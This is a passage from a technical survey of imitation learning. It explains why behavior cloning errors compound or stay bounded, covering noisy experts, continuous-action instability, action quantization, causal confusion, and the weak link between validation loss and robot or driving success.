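Querying the expert may also let the learner avoid learning something difficult. In one constructed two-decision task, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and the right second action makes up for a wrong first one. A method that has only recordings must learn the pattern, but DAgger can skip it and learn the correction from a few episodes. In a similar task, it helps if the expert reports how bad the outcome of each action would be, although a learner can use this information only if it visits states of its own.

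The learner can also look for informative states. In the fog example, we could add a test track with a fog machine. The expert never goes there, so the recordings don't include it, and nothing in DAgger leads the learner there. A learner that drove to the track could find out almost immediately which policy is right. Foster and colleagues admit that constructions like these are somewhat contrived and that interaction has helped in many real experiments. They note, however, that those studies typically did not isolate the effect of the training penalty. Ross and Bagnell, for example, used a squared hinge loss, which does not fit the probability of whole episodes.

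### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues chose tasks whose length they could vary. In each task, the expert was a neural network. The learner started from new random weights but had the same architecture, which guaranteed realizability. They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 per episode on average at every horizon.

In Walker2d, a simulated figure earns reward for walking to the right. In Beamrider, an Atari game, the player scores by destroying enemies. The researchers made both experts deterministic by having them always take the mean or the most probable action. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 decisions, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suspect that the longer recordings helped because they contained more decisions to learn from.

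Two other tasks gave less favorable results. In a simple driving game with lanes and obstacles, performance fell slightly at longer horizons. In a small language-generation task, a transformer had to complete strings of three types of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Its shortfall clearly increased with the length of the completion, even though it used the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming more complex, which makes L larger. They measured complexity roughly by the product of the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. This product grew with the horizon in the bracket task, but much less in the driving game.

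Walker2d is close to the ideal case for the theory because a walking figure repeats the same movements however long it walks. The bracket task better represents jobs in which a longer episode also demands more skill, and in that task the learner needed more recordings to do equally well.

The experiments also don't establish that the logarithmic penalty is responsible for the flat curves. In Walker2d and the driving game, a squared penalty worked about as well. For Walker2d this may be because the two penalties are nearly equivalent for the type of policy used. In Beamrider the squared version failed to learn even from 500 recordings, which the researchers attributed to numerical trouble or poor tuning. Within a single Walker2d training run, however, the logarithmic penalty on held-out recordings tracked the learner's reward closely, while some policies with nearly the same squared penalty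 earned quite different rewards.

### An expert who slips

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert whose recorded actions are not always the ones we want. They model it as

$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s),$$

where η is the probability of a slip and ν is the distribution of actions when the expert slips. The learner has access only to this noisy expert, but we compare its performance with that of the clean expert π*. The model could describe a person who makes occasional typing errors, or a language model that sometimes picks a bad word because its output is partly random.

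Suppose the robot arm carries a glass across a kitchen in 300 decisions, and the expert has a 2% chance of dropping it at each one. Only about one recording in 430 would show how to set the glass down at the far end. A policy that never dropped the glass would reach the far end every time, so it would need to know how to set the glass down. If the kitchen were twice as long, only about one recording in 184,000 would show this.

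The general result has the same form. For a deterministic clean expert, and even if the learner knows η and ν, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance to the clean expert is L/N multiplied by about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. At a slip rate of 1%, this factor is roughly 3 for 100 decisions and 24,000 for 1,000. Sriraman and colleagues show, by constructing tasks, that no method restricted to the recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The growth becomes serious once η is well above 1/T, which is an average of one slip per episode.

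This does not contradict Foster and colleagues, whose method still learns to imitate the noisy expert efficiently. But on such tasks, a policy can be very close to the noisy expert and far from the clean one.

If the learner controls the arm and the expert only states what it would do, a slip produces one wrong label but doesn't make the arm drop the glass. Suppose we compare the learner's predictions with the noisy expert's labels on the learner's own trajectories. Sriraman and colleagues show that, when the clean expert is deterministic, the learner's distance to it is then larger by a factor of at most about $(1-\eta)^{-2}$, up to a constant, for any horizon.

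The learner still has to make its predictions match those labels. The NAIL algorithm starts with equal weight on all candidate policies and lets the weighted mixture act. After each episode, it gives more weight to the policies that assigned higher probability to the noisy expert's answers. For experts in general, the guarantee requires a number of episodes that grows with T², far more slowly than exponentially. A variant for deterministic experts removes the dependence on T and doesn't need to know η or ν. It works if, despite the noise, the right action always remains more probable than any single wrong one.

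In an experiment designed around this problem, a small transformer was trained to add 31 digits from 0 to 6, modulo 7, by writing the running total after each digit. The teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and once a total was wrong, everything after it was random. Only about 3 in 1,000 recordings had no errors. Behavior cloning learned nothing useful, even when trained on more than a million recordings. Two practical versions of NAIL, which used ordinary gradient descent in place of the weighting scheme, reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher made no errors, behavior cloning learned fastest.

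Standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores each step of the student's own outputs during training, also failed with the noisy teacher. The student chose its digits partly at random, while the NAIL versions always took the most probable digit, and each random error led to a state where this teacher's answers were meaningless. Sriraman and colleagues describe the noise as a worst case. With milder noise or shorter sums, a few errors in the recordings sometimes made cloning learn faster, perhaps because the recordings then included some states off the usual path.

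### Which assumptions hold outside the proofs

Shared parameters are the easiest condition to meet. Foster and colleagues observe that almost all practical imitation learning uses one network for every step. The tasks with a separate table for each step are therefore a poor guide to robots or language models. Even with shared parameters, L can still grow with the length of a task, as it did in the bracket experiment.

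Whether the total reward stays bounded depends on how we score the task. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, so R is 1 however long the solution is. If we penalize a car for every moment it spends outside its lane, R grows with the length of the drive. The scoring affects the units of the result more than the difficulty of learning, since the learner may lose the same share of the episode in both cases.

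Clean labels are harder to guarantee on long tasks. On the five-minute drive, one slip per episode is an error rate of 0.03%, and few human drivers are that consistent. But the exponential result applies only when we want to match an expert without slips, on tasks where a slip hides what the expert would have done later. A driver who drifts and then recovers still shows how to drive the rest of the road, and the recovery may also be useful, as Pomerleau argued.

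Realizability is the most doubtful of the four. Sriraman and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter language model to imitate a one-billion-parameter one on school mathematics problems. At its ordinary setting, the teacher solved about 60% of the test problems, and all the methods that queried it on the student's outputs did much better than cloning. The best raised the student's score from 9% to about 40%. Sriraman and colleagues consider the student likely misspecified, and added noise can't explain the gap at this setting. When they made the teacher so random that it solved no problems, cloning fell below the student's starting score. At least one version of NAIL still improved on that score, although the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the other did.

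Foster and colleagues extend their guarantee to misspecified learners, but the extra term depends on how well the best policy in Π reproduces whole episodes. Suppose that on the five-minute drive this policy gives the expert's action a probability of 99.9% at every step. It then gives the whole sequence of 3,000 actions a probability of only about 5%. This makes the extra term in the limit on D² about 6, but D² can never be more than 2, so the guarantee rules nothing out. More recordings would reduce L/N but leave this term unchanged.

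## Why is the problem worse when actions are continuous?

The guarantees discussed so far are based on how often the learner's action exactly matches the expert's. An exact match is almost impossible when the action is a steering angle or the torque at a robot's joint. If the driver turned the wheel by 3.20 degrees and the network outputs 3.21, the two disagree, although no passenger would notice the difference.

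More recordings don't solve this. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie) considers a learner that must reconstruct an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. With N exact samples, the learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/N. In the worst case, however, its probability of predicting the exact value at a new point is zero, so its error rate ε is 1 for every N. Since every prediction is slightly off, the imitator's performance depends on how large the errors are and whether the system shrinks or enlarges the deviations they cause.

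### Deviations that shrink and deviations that grow

Suppose the learner and the expert start at the same place in identical cars. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the cars after t decisions. At each decision the existing distance is multiplied by a factor g, and the learner's inaccuracy adds a small amount b:

$$e_{t+1}=g\,e_t+b,\quad e_0=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t=b\,(1+g+\dots+g^{t-1}).$$

The table shows the distance when b is 0.001 meters, or one millimeter.

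| Factor g | After 10 decisions | After 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 m | 0.010 m |
| 1 | 0.010 m | 0.100 m |
| 1.05 | 0.013 m | 2.61 m |
| 2 | 1.023 m | no longer meaningful |

If the distance doubles each time, the car is more than a meter out of place after ten decisions, which is one second of driving. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, the sum approaches b/(1 − g) and never exceeds one centimeter, however long the drive. The learner is equally accurate in every row. Factors of 1.05 and 1 would be hard to tell apart in a short test, since the distances after ten decisions differ by only three millimeters.

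The factor g depends on the policy as well as the car. Suppose an offset would grow by 20% without correction, and the driver's correction removes half of the original offset. Then g is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. If an imitator removes only a tenth, g is 1.1. Imitation errors can therefore do harm in two ways, by adding to b and by changing g.

A tiny change in g can determine whether errors grow or shrink. Suppose an expert leaves any offset unchanged, so that g is 1, and two imitators make corrections that are wrong by 1% of the offset, in opposite directions. Both incur the same squared penalty in any given state, one ten-thousandth of the squared offset. But over 1,000 decisions, a factor of 1.01 multiplies an initial offset by about 21,000, while a factor of 0.99 almost eliminates it. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a linear system the loss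 can grow exponentially with the horizon even though the squared penalty stays small. The paper proposes this as a model for what happened when imitators were trained to control the simulated walker Walker2d. Their reward could change sharply from one training update to the next while the penalty barely changed.

### What it means for a system to be stable

Control theory calls a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. The version that matters here compares two runs of the same system, with states $s_t$ and $s'_t$ and actions $a_t$ and $a'_t$. The system is *exponentially incrementally stable* if there are constants c ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that, for any two runs,

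$$\|s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\|\ \le\ c\lambda^{t}\,\|s_1-s'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}c\lambda^{t-k}\,\|a_k-a'_k\|.$$

The first term is what remains of the difference between the starting states, and the sum adds up what remains of each difference between the actions. A single action error of size b can add at most cb to the difference between the states at the next step, cλb at the step after that, then cλ²b, and so on. The total over all later steps is at most cb/(1 − λ). With c = 1 and λ = 0.9, that limit is ten times the original error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes stability as the continuous analog of recoverability, the property that keeps the recovery cost u small.

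A system is stable in *open loop* if it recovers from disturbances without a policy reacting to its state, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. It is stable only in *closed loop* if it needs a competent policy to keep correcting it, like a broomstick balanced on a palm. In many robot arms, the policy outputs a desired position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand toward it. Zhang and colleagues explain that this makes the arm stable in open loop from the imitator's point of view.

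If the system is stable under the learner's control, errors do not compound. Suppose the cost changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the state or action, and the learner's action changes by at most ℓ for each unit of change in the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most (2 + ℓ)c/(1 − λ) times the training error, which is the total size of the learner's action errors on the expert's states over the episode. With c = 1, λ = 0.9 and ℓ = 1, the factor is 30 at any horizon. But a system that is stable under the expert's control may be unstable under a close imitator's, even if it is also stable with no control.

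### Two machines with identical recordings

The proof rests on a pair of machines that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Each has a state of two numbers, x and y, and takes two commands, v and w. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.2, the machines move as follows:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's v | Expert's w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1.2x + 0.3y + v | −0.3x + 0.6y + w | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.3x |
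| Machine 2 | −0.95x + 0.3y + v | 0.6y + w | 0.95x − 0.3y | 0 |

Without any commands, both machines settle at x = y = 0. In Machine 1, an offset in x would on its own grow by 20% per step, but it pushes y the opposite way, and y then pulls x back. Each expert also keeps its machine stable, by setting x to 0 in one step and multiplying y by 0.6.

Suppose the demonstrations start with x at 0. Both experts then choose v = −0.3y and w = 0, so x stays at 0 and y shrinks by 40% per step. The recordings from the two machines are identical. They show perfectly how to handle y but contain no information about how to correct x.

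A learner that copies this behavior sets v = −0.3y when x is 0. Eventually x will be slightly different from 0, and the learner will add some correction kx to v. If the policy is smooth, k is nearly constant close to x = 0, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. The copied command cancels the effect of y on x, so the next x is (1.2 + k)x in Machine 1 and (k − 0.95)x in Machine 2. The offset shrinks in Machine 1 only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in Machine 2 only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of k works for both.

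The best compromise is k = −0.125, which makes the offset grow by 7.5% per step in both machines. An offset of one millimeter then becomes 1.4 meters after 100 steps. Using the right correction for Machine 1 is worse if the machine is actually Machine 2, because the offset then more than doubles and changes sign at each step. Giving no commands would be safe in both machines, but it would not imitate how the expert handles y.

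The construction must also make the learner leave x = 0. In the full version, half the episodes start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a curved function that a finite number of recordings can't determine exactly. The expert's action there brings the machine exactly to rest, and it stays at rest until the recording ends. The learner's action is slightly different and leaves a small offset in x.

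### The lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any method that learns only from N demonstrations and returns a *simple* policy. A simple policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and is either deterministic or adds random noise that does not depend on the state. Let $E_N$ be a training error that some such method can guarantee on every task in the family. For each method there is then a task on which, leaving out constants,

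$$\text{extra cost}\ \gtrsim\ \min\{1.05^{T}E_N,\ m\}.$$

The ceiling m depends on how steep and sharply curved the learned policy is allowed to be. In every task, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the dynamics are stable both with and without the expert. The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 decisions and exceeds 17,000 at T = 200. In one version of the family, $E_N$ falls in proportion to 1/N, so adding 14 decisions to the task roughly doubles the number of demonstrations needed to keep the cost low.

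A better training procedure doesn't help, because the theorem restricts only the learned policy, not how it is learned. The theorem covers behavior cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals from the recordings, and offline reinforcement learning, even if the method has access to the true costs. The probability of large errors also stays above a fixed level, so they are not confined to rare episodes.

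If the dynamics are allowed to be unstable in open loop, like the broomstick, the error can grow as fast as 2^T, and this result holds for any learned policy. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a horizon of 100.

### Ways around the lower bound

The theorem fails if the learner already has an exact description of how the machine moves, since it could then consider only policies that keep that machine stable. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the three restrictions on simple policies defeats their construction. They illustrate this with a machine that has a single number as its state:

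$$s_{t+1}=\pm\,1.5\,s_t+a_t .$$

The sign is fixed but unknown to the learner (1.5 is an example; any known factor above 1 would do). A smooth policy has to choose one correction and will be wrong for one of the signs. Other policies can do better:

- A policy that depends on time can alternate between the corrections −1.5s and +1.5s. The wrong one triples the offset, and the right one removes it on the next step. A policy that remembers its last state and action can work out the sign and then always correct properly.
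- A policy with randomness that depends on the state can flip a coin between the two corrections. After ten steps, the chance that the offset is still there is only 1 in 1,024. In that unlucky case it has grown by a factor of 59,049, but because the cost per step has a maximum, such rare disasters add little to the average.
- A policy that is not smooth can choose its correction by the size of the offset, with the sign switching from one size band to the next. A wrong correction then moves the offset into a band where the policy applies the right one.

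Simchowitz and colleagues offer these controllers as informal evidence for why two common practices in robotics may work, though the controllers themselves are impractical and don't help in the high-dimensional unstable tasks. The first practice is action chunking, where the policy chooses several actions before observing the state again. The second is using diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Engineers usually justify diffusion models by noting that people perform the same task in different ways, but here these models could help even when the expert always acts the same way.

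Varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over all directions, the recordings contain the corrections that were missing for x. For a smooth deterministic learner with a small enough training error, the extra cost is then at most the training error times a factor proportional to T. This bound requires the system to be stable under the expert's control, but the system may be unstable in open loop. Adding noise while the expert acts is one way to obtain varied demonstrations.

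Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a version of their construction. With ordinary behavior cloning, the policies performed worse in rollouts as training continued, even though their error on held-out recordings fell. Random commands outperformed every learned policy over long runs, because the system is stable in open loop and their effects died away. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and executing actions in chunks improved them further. However, the researchers designed the task to be difficult, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary robots face a similar one.

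### Rounding the actions

Another response is to make the actions discrete. Many recent robot policies use the same kind of network as language models, which chooses each output from a finite list. Engineers therefore *quantize* the actions, replacing each one with the nearest item on a list. A steering range of 60 degrees could be divided into 120 bins of half a degree each, and a policy that outputs the center of the correct bin would be off by at most a quarter of a degree.

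The learner can now match the recorded bin exactly, but rounding introduces its own error at every step. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, work out how this error combines with the error from having a limited number of recordings. For an expert that acts partly at random, their limit on the extra cost is, up to constants,

$$T\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}+T^2\Delta,$$

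where Δ is the average rounding error and L again measures the size of the policy class. More recordings reduce the first term only. Narrower bins reduce the second, although they also give the learner more actions to choose between, which may increase L.

The second term grows with the square of the horizon, far more slowly than 1.05^T, provided that the class contains the quantized expert, the reward changes gradually with the state and action, and the system is stable around the expert's trajectories. The probabilities that a policy gives to its actions must also change gradually with the state. If an offset of one centimeter changes these probabilities by at most 1%, then a car that is one centimeter off the expert's path can make the same choice as a car on the path at least 99% of the time. When it does, the stable dynamics bring it back to the path.

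Ordinary smoothness is a weaker condition than this. Suppose a deterministic policy changes its angle from 3.20 to 3.21 degrees when the car moves by a centimeter. The angle has barely changed, but the probability of choosing 3.20 has dropped from 1 to 0. Cao and Xie use this difference to reconcile their result with the exponential lower bound, which still applies to such policies. Adding random noise to the policy makes its probabilities change more gradually, but the noise counts as imitation error.

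For deterministic experts, Cao and Xie use a relaxed condition that ignores differences of a few bin widths. Uniform bins satisfy it if the expert's actions change slowly enough from one state to the next. The T² term then disappears, and the remaining performance gap grows in proportion to T. Cao and Xie also prove that, with a deterministic expert, methods that fit each step without using data from later steps have a worst-case gap of at least about T(1/N + Δ), so neither unlimited data nor perfect rounding would be enough alone.

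The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn their list of representative actions from the demonstrations, which makes rounding accurate for the actions the expert uses most. Cao and Xie construct a stable task with a smooth, deterministic expert where such a list has a tiny average error on the expert's states. The quantized expert still loses a fixed share of the reward at every step, even with unlimited data. A learned list can assign two almost identical actions to very different items. Uniform bins prevent this because they limit the rounding error for every action, including those that are rare in the demonstrations.

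Cao and Xie also propose a method that does not need the condition on the policy's probabilities. The learner fits a model that predicts the next state, starts it from the real initial state, and runs the policy inside it. The robot then carries out the resulting list of actions without observing its actual state. Because the policy receives only simulated states, which should resemble the expert's, the rounding term falls from T²Δ to TΔ. The method requires an accurate model of the whole episode, which Cao and Xie acknowledge can be difficult to learn, so they suggest applying the method over shorter stretches.

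### Why the favorable results still hold

Foster and colleagues found that cloning with the logarithmic penalty can avoid the extra factor of T. This seems to conflict with the exponential lower bound, but the two results use different measures of error and different assumptions about what the learner can match. Both allow the learner to choose from a class that contains the expert, so realizability does not explain the difference.

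For deterministic experts, the favorable guarantee depends on ρ, the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode. A network that outputs a steering angle has settings that vary continuously, so the recordings don't rule out a range of nearly identical policies. If the network outputs a bell curve over angles, its probability of choosing a deterministic expert's exact angle is zero, as Cao and Xie point out. ρ is then 1, and the guarantee only limits the learner's loss to R, the most it could lose in any episode anyway.

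The results for random experts can be informative about continuous actions if the expert's own variation is large compared with the learner's error. Suppose a driver's steering angle in a given state has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the learner matches that spread but its mean is off by 0.1 degrees. The squared Hellinger distance D² for that decision is about 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 2. If the driver's standard deviation were only 0.01 degrees and the learner matched it, the same 0.1-degree error would make D² almost exactly 2.

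The theorem for deterministic experts cannot explain the flat Walker2d curves, because the actions in that task are continuous. The curves are more likely flat because small errors in the walker's movements mostly died away over the horizons tested. Foster and colleagues caution that their comparison of methods may not account for geometric structure, such as the distance between two actions.

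## Why does low error on held-out demonstrations not predict success?

A common test in machine learning is to set some of the data aside, train on the rest, and measure the error on the held-out part. In imitation learning the data are demonstrations, and engineers call the error on the held-out ones the *validation loss*. Computing it usually takes minutes. A *rollout*, an episode in which the policy acts and each action affects the next state, takes a person's time and may damage the robot.

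Held-out demonstrations can show that a network has merely memorized its training recordings, but not that it steers badly from the edge of the lane, because the same careful driver produced both sets. In the earlier lane example, the validation error would be only about 1.05%, compared with 10.8% when the network drives. Recording more held-out drives would only make the 1.05% estimate more precise. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), known as the robomimic study, found that more validation data did not make the validation loss a better guide to which policies were good.

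### Copying the last action

Error on held-out demonstrations and success at the task can even rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose a driver brakes for obstacles ten times during a five-minute drive, for three seconds each time. At ten decisions a second, the driver brakes in 300 of the 3,000 decisions. Now compare two networks, one that always repeats the previous action and one that uses only its view of the road but misjudges it in 2% of frames, at random.

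On a recording, the copier is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which happens 20 times. Its error rate is therefore 0.67%, a third of the watcher's. On the road, the watcher makes about 60 mistakes, most of them lasting a tenth of a second. The copier sets off without braking, so it never brakes. If a fault made it brake once, it would keep braking from then on. This failure doesn't show up on the recording because the recording supplies the driver's previous action at every frame, just as the correct inputs kept the marching program in step.

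Trained networks are rarely as crude as the copier, but they can also rely too much on the previous action. Spencer and colleagues call the result latching and trace reports of it back to a 2006 study of steering. Even a network that isn't given the previous action may be able to infer it from a few past camera images. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this version the copycat problem. Removing the past images also removes useful information, because a single image doesn't show how fast the truck in front is moving.

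### Wrong causes or missing states?

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain such failures as a mistake about cause and effect. They imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. For the other, a mask hides the dashboard. Both fit the recordings well, but the network that sees the light learns to brake when the light is on. It has taken an effect of braking for the cause, and the extra information has made it a worse driver.

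To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's inputs in five simulated tasks, including MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley, the one-legged jumper Hopper, and the Atari game Pong. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number drawn on the screen. They also trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they had lower validation loss than the networks without the previous action but earned less reward when they played.

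de Haan and colleagues also point to a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions had a better validation score than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). It drove only about half as far, 145 units against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

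The misleading input is hard to rule out partly because it is so informative. In the MountainCar recordings, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 bits for the two variables the expert used. Standard statistical tests for causes also failed on these recordings, because the state followed almost entirely from the previous state and action, so no variable seemed to add information that the others lacked.

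As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then finding out which subset works. To do this, they either let the network act and observe its total reward, or ask the expert what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions. After tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper, the network selected by reward performed nearly as well as one trained without the previous action as an input. Asking the expert also helped in these two tasks but not in the Atari games.

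Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis and see ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the learner's actions to its inputs. A confounder distorts the relationship between two variables when it influences both variables and the analyst hasn't accounted for it. In these experiments, the previous state and action influence both the current state and the current action, but the learner can observe all the variables. With unlimited recordings that cover every situation, and a policy class that contains the expert's policy, behavior cloning would find the right policy.

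Counting the frames in the braking example shows what they mean. If the brake light shows the previous decision, the recording contains these cases:

| | Brake light off | Brake light on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 2,690 frames | 10 frames |
| Something in the way | 10 frames | 290 frames |

In 2,980 frames, the light and the road suggest the same action. In the other 20 they differ, and the driver responds to the road, so a network that fits every frame cannot rely on the light. With enough recordings and a good enough network, cloning would learn to respond to the road. A network that has trouble recognizing obstacles can still achieve low error by relying on the light, but its few errors occur where they do the most damage. Once it starts braking on a clear road, it keeps braking and stays in the top right cell, where the driver spent only 0.33% of the time, so the density ratio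 is close to 300.

The experiments by de Haan and colleagues fit this explanation well. Two methods that do not look for causes also overcame the problem. DAgger, which has the expert label the states the learner visits, eventually did about as well as cloning without the previous action, though it needed hundreds of labels for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which compares the learner's rollouts with the demonstrations, trained about equally well with and without the previous action, but took around 1,500 episodes on Hopper.

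Spencer and colleagues also ran cloning with the previous action as an extra input, using 25 demonstrations. It made little difference in MountainCar (−105.4 points with it, −107.8 without) or in the running task HalfCheetah (4,338 with it, 4,388 without). In Walker2d the average score fell from 5,349 to 4,451, although the results varied widely. The extra input can therefore lower performance, but whether and how much it does depends on the task and the training.

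The causal account still helps engineers decide which inputs to suspect. The method of de Haan and colleagues needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. For the brake light, both accounts also lead to the same advice, which is to find out what the driver does when the light doesn't match the road conditions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't require asking the expert. It identifies misleading inputs by choosing the state in which an episode starts, then hides those inputs from the policy. The paper demonstrates the method on two small control systems.

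The two sides disagree less when the learner's inputs lack something the expert used. If a driver brakes because of a siren and the car has no microphone, even unlimited recordings won't help. Spencer and colleagues accept that this would be true confounding, but they ran no experiments on it. Cameras often miss part of what a human demonstrator knows, so their argument about fully observed tasks may not apply to many real robots.

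### Benchmarks that were too easy

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because cloning produced so little compounding error on the standard tests. On most of these tasks the clone matched its expert, so the tests couldn't show whether a more sophisticated method would do better. Spencer and colleagues got reasonable results from cloning where de Haan and colleagues had reported poor results, which suggests that some of the earlier failures came from how the clones were trained.

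Spencer and colleagues ask for tests in which the learner's policy class deliberately differs from the expert's, while the demonstrations still cover enough states to make success possible. All researchers would use the same expert or the same recordings. The score would be how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself visits. New methods would be compared with carefully tuned cloning and DAgger instead of a random policy and the expert. Spencer and colleagues warn that hiding part of the state is a risky way to make a test harder, because even DAgger may then be unable to solve it.

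Cloning can produce an unreliable policy even on a task where it scores well on average. Block and colleagues studied one such task, Walker2d, and made the learning problem as simple as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic expert, and a policy class that included the expert's network. The sharp swings in reward described earlier still appeared, while the validation loss fell smoothly.

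Block and colleagues then took a network that walked well and changed its weights in small steps along two directions that training might have taken. The validation loss changed gradually, while the reward jumped up and down. This may be because the expert walks close to falling over, so a tiny difference in the policy can decide whether the walker stays upright. The policies also received their own previous action as input, and this feedback may have contributed.

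The swings in performance between checkpoints persisted even when every training step used new demonstrations, and changing the network's size or type didn't remove them either. They shrank with much larger training batches, a rapidly falling learning rate, and, most of all, a running average of the network's weights over recent updates. The averaged network had smaller swings in every setup and never performed worse. Some other tasks, including a simulated humanoid, had milder swings even without these changes. On Walker2d, however, a single checkpoint chosen by its validation loss may make the simulated walker fall.

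### Prediction error and driving

Driving allows a more direct comparison, because a simulator can test many policies on the same trips. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks on between 0.2 and 80 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. They varied the recordings, the network and the training method, and evaluated the networks at several stages of training. Each driving test consisted of 25 trips among other vehicles and pedestrians. The main driving results and the validation recordings used for the offline test both come from a town and weather absent from the training data.

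Among the better half of the networks, ranked by offline error, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39, ignoring the sign, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Two networks had the same squared error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

When Codevilla and colleagues then added validation drives in which random noise had pushed the expert off course, the correlation rose to 0.54. It reached 0.77 with images from three cameras, two of them facing 30 degrees to the sides. These recordings contain views more like those a learner would see after drifting off course, so the improvement is good evidence that states missing from the validation data cause much of the mismatch. Pomerleau used shifted images in a similar way, but for training.

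The choice of error measure also mattered. With only the forward camera and no added noise, the correlation between absolute steering error and success was 0.61. It was 0.65 when the measure checked only whether the network steered left, right or straight on. Codevilla and colleagues expected better results from weighting errors by the car's speed, or from adding them up over several steps to capture a steady drift, but neither improved on the plain absolute error.

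Two networks in the same study had similar prediction errors, but one completed most trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A short, large error in a turn barely changes an average over hours of recordings, but it is enough to cause a crash. The networks controlled only the steering, while the automated expert supplied the throttle and brake, so they couldn't get stuck braking. The results may therefore understate how misleading offline scores can be for a policy that controls the whole car.

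### When several actions are right

There is a further problem with robot arms, because they can often do a task well in more than one way. In the robomimic study, the best policies for the Square task succeeded in 80.7% of attempts, averaged over three training runs, while the policies with the lowest validation loss succeeded in only 2.7%. For the Transport task, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. In many cases, validation loss and success rate both rose during training.

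A rising loss can be harmless. Suppose demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. With the logarithmic penalty, a policy that gives each side a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. A policy that chooses left with a probability of 99.9% has an average loss of about 3.5, although it passes the obstacle just as safely. With the squared penalty, the policy with the lowest loss steers between the two paths and hits the obstacle. Some of the robomimic results may have a similar cause, separate from any problem with unfamiliar states.

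For some recent policies, the validation loss doesn't directly measure error in the actions. Diffusion policies and related methods learn to remove noise added to demonstrations, and their loss averages the error in removing it over all noise levels. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found that this loss rose to between 2 and 5.3 times its initial value during training, while the error in the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

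### Arms that never started

Cowling compared policies' offline scores with their results in 930 rollouts on a low-cost robot arm, which had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Each policy's offline score was the average error in its actions on 25 held-out demonstrations. The study covered four kinds of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations: ACT, which predicts a sequence of actions directly; Diffusion Policy; and SmolVLA and π0.5, which had already been trained on other data.

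Cowling reports rank correlations between error and success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success and +1 would mean the reverse. Within each kind of policy, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to −0.88. We would expect this if both scores simply improved with more demonstrations, and the number of demonstrations alone predicted success about as well as error did. Among policies of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, the relationship disappeared. For example, the errors of four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations differed by only about 1%, but the policies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

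Ranking different kinds of policy by error put them in almost the reverse order of their success, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success at 200 demonstrations. The version of Diffusion Policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The reversed ranking is partly due to measurement, because Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on 24 steps at a time and ACT on 100, and predictions get worse further into the future. But the main failure was that the arm never left its resting position, which happened in 96% of rollouts for that version of Diffusion Policy, 47% for SmolVLA, and none for ACT or π0.5.

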